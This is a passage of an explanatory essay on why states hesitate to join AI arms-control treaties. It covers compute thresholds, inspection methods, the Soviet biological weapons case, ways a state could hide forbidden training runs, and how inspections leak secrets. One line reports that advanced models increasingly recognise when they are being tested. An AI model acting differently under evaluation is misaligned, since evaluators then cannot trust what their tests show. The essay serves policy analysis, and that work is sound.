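# Why States Hesitate to Join AI Arms-Control Treaties: Hidden Cheating and Secrets Lost Through Inspection

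## What an AI arms-control agreement would limit and how compliance would be checked

In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons or military activities that each would otherwise pursue without restraint. Under an AI arms-control agreement, each party would accept limits on how it builds AI systems, or on what it uses them for, because the others accept the same limits. States that would gain from such an agreement may still refuse it. A state may fear clandestine noncompliance, in which a rival signs the agreement, breaks it in secret and gains a lead over the party that kept it. It may also fear leakage, in which foreign inspectors learn military, state or industrial secrets while checking compliance. Openness that reduces the fear of cheating tends to increase the fear of leakage.

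*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to check compliance with AI agreements. (A GPU is the type of chip on which most advanced AI runs.) It divides such an agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them and settle disputes, and technical mechanisms to check compliance. States' fears of hidden cheating and lost secrets mainly concern the checking. But what inspectors would have to see depends on what the rules forbid, so the rules need explaining first, and understanding them requires some idea of how developers build AI.

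### Training, weights and compute

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on large amounts of text, images or other data, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid for the training. Using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A single use takes far less computation than training, though millions of uses add up.

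Training and inference both run on specialised chips, which developers usually gather by the thousand in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy supplies of electricity and cooling. The processing power used is called compute and is commonly measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so the parties must check all compute beyond it. They can set the threshold as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second).

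Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^25 after a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A limit on total operations would apply to the training run, however slowly the developer carried it out, while a limit on operations per second would apply to the data centre, whatever its owner used it for. An outsider who knows only the number of chips, their speed and their hours of operation can calculate the largest training run that could have taken place there, but can't tell whether one did, because the chips might have been used to answer customers' questions instead.

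Why build rules around compute at all? Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to place under verifiable control than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Compute also tracks what models can do. The most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale, so training compute serves as a useful though imperfect stand-in for capability, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it argues for an international halt.)

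Compute is a seriously imperfect stand-in for capability. *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay in the defence publication War on the Rocks by Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes two ways it can fail. Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same compute, so a training run that stays under the threshold may eventually produce what the threshold was meant to prevent. Reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem while in use, can also gain new abilities without a new training run. A compute threshold therefore gives warning that something important may be under way, and the parties would have to keep revising it.

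### What the rules could cover

A cap on the size of training runs is perhaps the easiest rule to state. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also of MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, but would not restrict current, safe applications. Wasil and colleagues consider a companion rule that might restrict the size, number, location or internal networking of data centres.

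Other rules would apply once a model exists. States could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, or could forbid certain uses, such as using an advanced model for further AI research that might run out of control. Test results would be hard to verify, since a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it deploys. MIRI adds that the science of these evaluations is immature and that, as of 2026, the abilities of AI systems are growing faster than evaluators' capacity to measure them, so even an honest test might miss a dangerous ability.

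An agreement could also restrict research. The proposal by Scher and colleagues covers dangerous AI research as well as training, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states might check compliance with such limits. Restricting research is attractive because a rule that covers only compute becomes less effective if better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

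Military uses have the longest diplomatic history. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so its operator may not know exactly what it will strike or when. This category only partly overlaps with AI. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and a remotely controlled drone may leave every decision about force to a person. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 gave the parties two more years to develop an instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding.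 The United States and China have dealt with military AI separately. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) refers to their November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the US Treasury secretary's account of a broader understanding two years later.

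Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements on AI into five families: states might transfer knowledge to one another, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources for a common project, prepare jointly for emergencies, or regulate the development and use of AI under shared rules. Arms control belongs to the last family, which is among the hardest to verify. They judge that states could already verify a pooling agreement, that rules on computation in data centres are unverifiable today but could become verifiable after five years of serious effort, and that rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain only partly verifiable even then. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers will be able to spread a training run over many distant data centres at little cost, but the five-year figure is still a forecast about equipment that nobody has yet installed.

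News coverage to early December 2026 shows no AI agreement in force that provides for international inspection. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not apply to national defence, and it leaves follow-up to a conference of the parties and oversight bodies inside each state, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The European Union ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it needs five ratifications to enter into force, and in September Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that the EU's was still the only one. Under an accord with the White House, leading American AI companies form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors, as CNA's *US administration officials met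 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes, but no foreign government carries out inspections.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Policing a treaty involves three tasks that people often speak of as one. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification is judging from that information whether the party is complying. Enforcement is what the other parties do if they conclude that it is not.

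Better instruments improve monitoring, but governments must still decide how much doubt to accept. Daley gives the example of the early 1963 negotiations on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed three a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about tolerable uncertainty rather than technical findings. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban, so that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

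Wasil and colleagues argue that verification should be early enough for the other parties to learn of a violation before it yields any real advantage, and reliable enough that a violation is very likely to be detected. They treat enforcement separately, and note that small-scale chip smuggling would call for a milder response than a forbidden training run. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market.

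Wasil and colleagues divide sources of evidence about compliance into three kinds, according to whose cooperation each requires. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it can use without entering the other state's sites. For example, an infrared satellite image can reveal the heat from a large data centre. A state might try to hide a data centre by building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

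Inspectors could gather closer evidence if the host let them into its data centres. They could read the identifier on each chip and compare the list with the host's declared inventory. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, set a precedent by providing for eighteen on-site inspections a year. Its inspectors had narrow, structured tasks, such as confirming how many warhead-carrying vehicles were on a deployed missile. Even with inspectors visiting a data centre, the host could still conceal hardware or doctor the activity logs.

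Features built into chips could provide evidence of compliance without an inspector visiting. For example, a chip could exchange signals with several servers in known locations, and the delays would show roughly where the chip was, because a signal can travel only so far in a given time. This evidence would not be very reliable with current chips. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the private cryptographic key that a chip uses to identify itself, then use it to fake the chip's location. Many advanced chips already in circulation also lack such features.

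People are another source of evidence, but they are hard to classify. Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowers among national technical means because a foreign government can encourage them without the host country's permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts personnel in a separate category, alongside on-chip and off-chip methods.

These sources cannot always replace one another. A satellite may find a building full of chips, but it cannot show what the chips are computing, so Harack and colleagues consider unilateral methods of limited use for checking rules on computation. Verifying a compute threshold would have to rely largely on access or on the chips themselves, and both require the cooperation of the suspected state.

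### The reference case

Daley examines these difficulties using an imagined agreement he calls a reference case. The United States and China each agree to declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold is forbidden unless the state has declared it and allows it to be monitored. The agreement doesn't limit the size of runs, so both sides continue developing AI, but each gets warning of what the other is doing. Daley describes this as a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but still a useful one.

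In outline, each government would legally require its laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, in which any later alteration would show. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, or reports on chip use, and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, a visit under rules that let the host cover parts of the site while still answering the inspectors' question. The two states would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

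Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, stress that a broad goal has to become a concrete, checkable claim before anyone can verify it. In the reference case, the goal of avoiding surprise becomes at least two claims. The first is that specific chips in a declared building performed a stated amount of computation between stated dates, for the run the state had announced. The second is that no run above the threshold took place anywhere else. Records and visits can support the first claim, but no quantity of records from declared sites can establish the second on their own.

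Daley built the case for analysis and says it is not a model for direct implementation. A real agreement would need the help of other countries that host relevant chips, cloud services or parts of a training run. He also assumes that the two governments want mutual warning. He argues that this is plausible if both expect development to continue, neither thinks a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly, and a rushed effort to catch up after a surprise would do more harm than concealment would do good. If a lead in AI might prove decisive and durable, the state in front would have little reason to accept monitoring, even with better verification.

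## The fear of secret cheating

In Daley's reference case, the United States and China promise to declare every training run above a threshold. A government that ordered such a run and deliberately left it undeclared would be engaged in clandestine noncompliance. Other problems can look much the same from outside. A government might announce its withdrawal and then train whatever it likes, though its rivals would then know it had left the treaty. The parties might read the text differently, for instance on whether later fine-tuning counts towards the size of the original run. Or an operator might miscount its chips, exceed the threshold by accident and correct the record when someone points out the error.

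Secret cheating differs from all of these because it is both deliberate and concealed, and monitors can observe neither the intent nor the concealment directly. A satellite image of an unreported data centre looks the same whether a ministry forgot to report the building or hid it. Better detection also does little about open withdrawal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge that their methods for finding covert violations would not prevent overt ones. For overt violations, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the offender's AI work.

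The argument against signing is roughly that cheating would gain a state something valuable, that the state could hide the cheating, and that the others would find out too late to respond, if they found out at all. A state that kept its word would therefore be exposed to one that had not. The argument depends on each of these claims, and some are stronger than others.

### What it takes to deter a cheat

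A government's incentive to cheat depends on the chance of detection and the penalty as well as the potential gain. Suppose a government gains G from an undetected violation, loses L if the others catch it, and gets zero from honest compliance. If p is the probability of detection, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative only when p exceeds G/(G + L). With G = 4 and L = 1, detection must be more than 80% likely for cheating to be worse than compliance. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured G or L for AI, and it is up to governments to decide how much detection is enough.

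A heavier penalty lowers the required detection probability. If L were 16 instead of 1, just above 20% would be enough. But the penalty only deters a state from cheating if it expects the others to impose it, and governments often have reasons not to.

The formula also assumes that a state loses the whole gain once the others catch it. If it keeps part of the gain, K, the required probability of detection rises to G/(G + L − K). With G = 4, L = 1 and K = 0.5, the required probability is about 89%, and once K is as large as L, even certain detection does not deter. This matters for AI because a state that trained a model in secret may still have a copy after the others protest, impose sanctions and shut down the building where it was trained.

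The later a violation is discovered, the more likely the violator is to keep some of what it gained. If monitors had a 10% chance of discovering a violation each quarter, another invented figure, and each quarter were independent of the ones before, their chance of discovering it would be 19% over two quarters and 57% over eight (1 − 0.9^8). They would need almost four years to reach 80%. To reach 80% within two quarters, they would need a chance of about 55% in each. A detection rate is therefore hard to judge without an estimate of how long the violation takes to give the violator an advantage. A data centre with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in under two weeks. Acquiring the chips beforehand and turning the model into a military or economic advantage afterwards would take longer, so monitors would have more than two weeks to detect the violation, though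 perhaps not two years.

More sensitive monitoring would catch more cheating but also raise more false alarms. Suppose one of 1,000 monitored sites is in breach, and a check has a 90% chance of catching it but also flags 2% of honest sites. On average the check produces 0.9 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so only about 4% of alarms are real. If inspectors ran a second, equally accurate check on every flagged site, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real, but the chance of missing the violator would rise from 10% to 19%. These figures are again illustrative, but the pattern holds wherever violations are rare and sites are many. Honest states would receive most of the accusations, and each accusation would bring a demand for access that they might have other reasons to resist.

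### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The fear of secret cheating is harder to dismiss because the Soviet Union secretly broke a major arms-control treaty for years. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft had also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony submitted to the US Congress. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, so the country was in breach from the moment the convention took effect in March 1975.

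The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants stood in reserve and could together begin producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network with a civilian cover story.

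An accident gave the first strong hint. In April and May 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Early the next year, press reports described an explosion at a secret military installation nearby. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts looked more closely at satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring only after these reports, and found possible corroboration. They had held the information for months without knowing what to look for. When Washington made its accusation in 1980, some allies and independent American experts thought the evidence thin, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) recalled. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), an epidemiological study in the journal Science, settled the question much later by showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind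 of the military facility.

The first detailed account from inside the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its leading institutes, who defected to Britain in late October 1989, more than fourteen years after the breach began. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the defection to March 1989. Leitenberg reports that senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure in 1992 that the programme had continued until March of that year. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its defence ministry's biological facilities to visits, but negotiations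 over the details collapsed in 1996, and the three main military sites were still closed in 2014.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the fear that a state can hide a violation and that others may discover it too late. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme, quotes their judgement that American intelligence on it in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". But the case does not show that inspections fail, because the Biological Weapons Convention provided for none.

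It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union gained from cheating. By 1990 its stockpiles still held only conventional strains, none genetically modified, and its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Leitenberg leaves open what Soviet leaders meant to use the weapons for. That should worry anyone who relies on the deterrence formula, which assumes that governments cheat only when they expect to gain. The Soviet system was so secretive, and left so much to its generals, that perhaps nobody with the power to stop the programme ever considered whether cheating was worthwhile.

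Soviet officials also suspected the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. When a Soviet delegation toured the former American facilities in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories later told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had briefed them on a continuing American programme that the Soviet Union had to match. The United States had also fed Moscow false hints of such a programme through a double agent. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, this may have reinforced an existing belief, while Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Within the Soviet programme, the belief that the Americans were secretly cheating helped to justify real violations, and the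 tour of the empty facilities had not dispelled it.

### What an AI cheat would have to hide

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets specific limits, which makes it easier to say what a violator would have to hide. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limits are strict by recent standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

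The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, sixteen chips running continuously would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small private cluster could run modest experiments but would struggle to break the ban. Breaking it quickly would require using many more chips at an undeclared site or misusing chips at a declared one.

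Satellite images and electricity records may reveal a large undeclared data centre, but smaller sites are harder to detect this way. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Chips come through a narrow supply chain and are more closely tied than any building to the activity that the parties want to limit.

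In a post responding to the objection that states would cheat, MIRI's technical governance team describes how few companies the AI chip supply chain depends on. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only two or three of its plants probably support the process that most AI chips use. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for this production. Inspectors could install cameras in the factories and count components at each stage, so that chips could not disappear between production and delivery.

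Such records would be much better at tracking new chips than old ones. They can show how many chips a factory made and who bought them, but the buyer may since have resold or hidden them. Nobody kept records of pre-treaty sales to the standard a treaty would need. China's growing domestic chip industry would also have to open its plants. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply records with mandatory reporting, intelligence, power-use monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that another party suspects.

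*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work will be the most effective means of finding covert projects. It suggests paying informants, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a government project would need protection more than money, so the paper also proposes asylum for informants and their families. The Soviet case shows that one informant can be very valuable but may take a long time to come forward. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Pasechnik was the first to defect.

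### Hidden work on declared chips

A government could also run forbidden work in a data centre that it had declared. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to taking off in a plane without air-traffic control noticing. It may be that hard if inspectors can question staff and examine the hardware freely, but a state worried about its secrets would be unlikely to allow that. It might prefer a meter on the power cable, which reveals far less.

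*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how much an external power meter could establish. Every arithmetic operation uses energy, so total energy use limits total computation. But the energy per operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the data and the chip's voltage, which the operator controls and the meter cannot detect. An inspector therefore has to allow for the possibility that the declared work used a lot of energy per operation. If it used less, the operator could have used the difference for undeclared work.

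These ranges come from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, which are older than the H100. In the main case, the operator declares work in a 16-bit number format. An honest operation in that format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the least energy a hidden operation used was about 0.51 picojoules, in an 8-bit format. The chip's idle power was uncertain by about 41 watts. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. Energy then limits hidden work to roughly 2.14h + 0.26, measured in multiples of everything the machine could do in the declared format during the observation period. More honest work provides more cover, but hidden work also needs free time on the machine, which limits it to 2(1 − h). The 2 appears because the chip runs twice as fast in the 8-bit format. The two limits meet at 1.16, when h is about 0.42.

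The figure of 1.16 is therefore an upper bound on the hidden operations that a power reading cannot rule out, as a multiple of one machine's full capacity in its declared format. It can exceed one because the hidden work may use the faster format. The bound assumes the value most favourable to a cheat for every unknown quantity, and perhaps no real workload could achieve all of them at once. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while matching the total energy of an honest run. The true worst case on this hardware thus lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is large for a treaty that depends on knowing how much computation took place.

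Extra information would narrow the gap. The upper bound would fall to 0.34 if inspectors could re-run the declared work, measure its energy use, and establish the chip's clock speed and how it moved its data. No deployable method yet lets them establish the clock speed and data movement, and without that knowledge, re-running the work leaves the bound near one. The bound falls to 0.071 on the assumption that the hidden work resembles two configurations of an AI model that the team measured, and to 0.059 if inspectors can also rule out the idle power of a cold chip. A treaty could not guarantee either of these last two figures, because they depend on what the cheat chooses to do.

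Even the figure of 1.16 holds only if nobody has tampered with the meter and the declared work ran in the declared format. The energy readings came from the chip's own counter. An external meter would also register cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the uncertainty. The bound applies to a single chip, and nobody has yet extended it to a data centre, where an operator could divide honest and hidden work among thousands of chips in many ways. A power meter might still be worth installing alongside other instruments, but it cannot be the main evidence of compliance.

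### Scattered runs and ageing thresholds

Distributed training, in which chips at several locations work on the same model, makes both kinds of hiding easier. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with as few as 5,000 chips each might together complete a large run, so an agreement that exempted such sites would leave a serious gap. Satellite images might show several buildings of ordinary size, each with power use that matched its declared business. Purchase records would be more useful because they could reveal that the chips at all the sites had the same buyer, unless the purchases went through unconnected companies.

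The links between the sites are a better target, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data to train a single model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal connections and an external one that is fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for joint training. They think this would need only minor modifications to existing technology. Inspectors would still have to know where the chips were, so the method would not prevent training at sites they had not found.

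Better algorithms would also quickly make a computing threshold less effective. Historical trends suggest that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it below the draft's monitoring threshold. Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed sevenfold, which equals about two years of ordinary progress.

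Satellites, electricity records and chip counts would show nothing unusual in such a case. Evaluators could test models for unexplained gains in ability, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes. But they could test only the models they had access to, and the more advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, eventually perhaps even ordinary consumer computers. Or they could restrict the research that reduces the computing power needed.

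### Forbidden research

Research is harder to detect than training because much of it needs little equipment. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" because no known method could reliably find every one in the world. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from the same evidence and estimates that the draft agreement's chip limits alone would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation.

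The paper lists 28 ways of checking compliance with research limits. Eight, including interviews, search warrants and sting operations, are for finding covert projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five apply to the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense; in one of these, national leaders publicly declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. The paper ranks the methods within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

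The methods vary widely in strength. An organisation could have five or more employees from different divisions certify that no forbidden work is under way, which costs little but which a determined government could easily get around. American intelligence agencies already use lie detectors, although scientists have not established that the devices work as a screening tool. Resident auditors would give stronger evidence, and they have a precedent in the US nuclear regulator, which has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also review a laboratory's code and report only signs of forbidden research, but inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with it.

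One proposal is for inspectors to check the training code on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had approved or published. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail at a larger scale, so a covert group would eventually want to test its discoveries on a big cluster, and under an agreement most big clusters would be monitored. These inspections would not stop a state with a large secret cluster of its own, but they would make small secret laboratories much less useful.

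A secret project also still needs skilled researchers. Frontier AI research plausibly depends on thousands or tens of thousands of people, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch and for colleagues to notice when someone disappears into a secret project. That advantage may not last. The catalogue anticipates that AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project with chips and a copy of a capable model would then need far fewer people who might defect or inform on it.

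### How much evasion a treaty could tolerate

MIRI's post expects "some leakage" under an agreement, meaning chips and research that escape the rules, but is optimistic that this would be too little to sustain a serious secret project. It guesses that monitors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stresses that nobody knows. The number should shrink as hidden chips wear out and further searches find others.

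Even 10,000 chips, the low end of that range, could together reach the draft's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, at 10^15 operations a second each. In under four months they could reach 10^26, the size above which an American executive order briefly required developers to report their training runs. In practice the missing chips would probably belong to many different owners, and no cluster runs at full speed all the time. But if a single government held most of them, the chip controls alone would not prevent a dangerous run, and improving algorithms would make the same hidden chips more useful each year. In that case, the argument for tolerating the evasion depends on the research restrictions and on enforcement. According to the post, MIRI has no settled definition of what research to restrict and no settled approach to verifying the restrictions.

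One reader of the post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which no treaty would bind, from buying up idle chips and recruiting researchers. MIRI replied that existing chips would stay in lawful use under monitoring, so there would be no glut of idle ones, and that governments would treat smuggling much as they treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction. For cheating by members, the post relies heavily on enforcement, which could extend to destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. It assumes that leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it soon. Leaders who believed this would accept intrusive checks and might well carry out such threats, but those who doubted it would have less reason to do either, and their rivals would know that.

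Secret cheating leaves a complying state worse off than having no treaty only to the extent that the state has held itself back, because without a treaty its rival could do the same work openly and on a larger scale. Daley's reference case puts no cap on training, so a complying state would hardly have held back, and if it discovered a secret run it could respond with its own laboratories and recent models. Under the MIRI draft, it would have halted frontier development, possibly for decades, and might no longer know what a hidden project could achieve, an objection that the post describes as "flying blind". Its author suggests that international authorities might run a closely supervised project to estimate a cheat's progress, but does not firmly endorse the idea, because that project could itself be dangerous. The draft does leave existing chips in place, so states that discovered a violation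 could resume development quickly. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments might one day have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

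## The fear of losing secrets through inspection

More inspectors and instruments would make a secret project harder to hide, but they would also bring a rival's officials closer to everything else the host's chips, laboratories and engineers were doing. For this reason, even a government that intended to comply fully with the treaty might refuse to sign.

Leakage is anything the inspecting side learns beyond whether the host is keeping the rule. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China agree to declare their largest training runs, so each has chosen to reveal that those runs exist and how large they are. If the inspectors who confirm the size also learn how the laboratory selected its training data, or that a neighbouring hall processes satellite images for an intelligence agency, that is leakage, whether or not they were looking for it. Much leakage would be harmless, so a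 government also has to consider what a rival could do with the information.

### What a state could lose

The weights of an advanced model are probably the most valuable file in a data centre. A rival that copied them and had enough chips could run the model at once. The owner might not notice, because the original would still be in place. The weights lose value as newer models surpass the old one.

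Training methods may stay useful for longer. A rival that learns which data to use, in what order and with which algorithm can improve every model it trains afterwards, though it still has to train those models itself. If a secret method were worth one year of the threefold annual progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a rival that learned it could do with 10,000 chips what previously took 30,000.

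Data centres also hold the text and code that developers train on, and whatever users submit to the finished models. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for work involving personal, corporate and state secrets, and that a future treaty might have to cover even those uses. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who never saw the content of the military work could still learn where it ran and how much computing it used, and a sudden increase might reveal that an operation was coming.

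Inspections could also reveal how to disable a data centre. Satellites can find the building, but they may not show which power line it depends on, how long its backup generators would last or which links connect it to other sites. An enemy could use these details in a war many years later, after the models in the building had become obsolete. Daley adds that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks lie. This would help a rival judge how fast the whole country could respond if the treaty broke down.

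### How secrets could get out

A host can cover a screen or a rack of servers, but it can't easily hide the size of a hall, the layout of the cabling or the number of people on a shift. Expert inspectors would notice more of this than novices, and anyone who can recognise forbidden training code can also learn from the permitted code beside it.

Instruments create records that a rival can study at leisure. A power meter that stored one total a month would reveal little about a laboratory's work, but one read every second might show when each run started, paused and failed. The parties can't just choose the least revealing instrument, because total energy use leaves room for so much hidden work. Inspectors could reduce that room by re-running the declared work, but they would need either the work itself or some protected way of running it.

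Reports that are harmless individually may reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a laboratory reports only the share of its chips in use each week. The figure stays near 95% for six weeks, drops to 20% for one, then returns to 95% for ten. A rival might guess that a large run had failed and restarted. If the laboratory had also advertised for cybersecurity specialists and ordered more chips for the spring, the rival could roughly infer what the model was for and when it would appear. Daley describes such inferences from run reports, power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply chains. Outages alone might show how reliable a country's computing is. He also warns that a rival can keep the data and analyse it again later with better AI systems, so a government that signs today can't know how much it is giving away.

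An inspector could also plant a microphone or malicious software, or start recruiting a technician. Harack and colleagues mention that a state might supply chips it had secretly modified to serve its own ends. The inspectors' own equipment could be modified in the same way. A planted device would keep leaking information after the visit, and limits on what inspectors may report would not stop it.

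### What a narrow channel can carry

Suppose a host could force everything the inspectors learned through a single channel and limit it to 1,000 bits (binary digits, each a 0 or a 1) a day. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, so it would take 8 billion days, or about 22 million years, to get through. But a 500-character description of a training method takes up about 4,000 bits and would get through in four days, and other secrets are even smaller.

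| Secret | Approximate size | Time at 1,000 bits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model (one trillion, at 8 bits each) | 8 trillion bits | 22 million years |
| Hourly chip use for 30 days, to the nearest percent | 5,000 bits | 5 days |
| Description of a training method (500 characters) | 4,000 bits | 4 days |
| Position of a site on Earth, to within a 10-metre square | 43 bits | 1 hour |
| Whether a site does military work | 1 bit | 1.5 minutes |

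The weights are two billion times larger than the description of the method, and no plausible change to the assumptions closes that gap. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the time needed to send them, to 11 million years. A channel a million times faster would still take about 22 years to send the 8-bit weights, but less than half a second to send the method. If the host allowed only one bit a day, meant to report whether the site was in compliance, a device rigged to send secrets instead would need about eleven years to send the method, but only six weeks to send the position of a secret site.

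These times hold only if the host controls the channel. Eight trillion bits are one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so an inspector who could connect a drive to the right machine might walk out with the weights. An expert could also memorise the 500 characters. A strict limit on bandwidth, backed by searches at the door, would therefore protect weights far better than ideas. To protect an idea, the host has to keep the inspectors and their instruments from encountering it.

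### Moscow in 1963 and Washington in 2001

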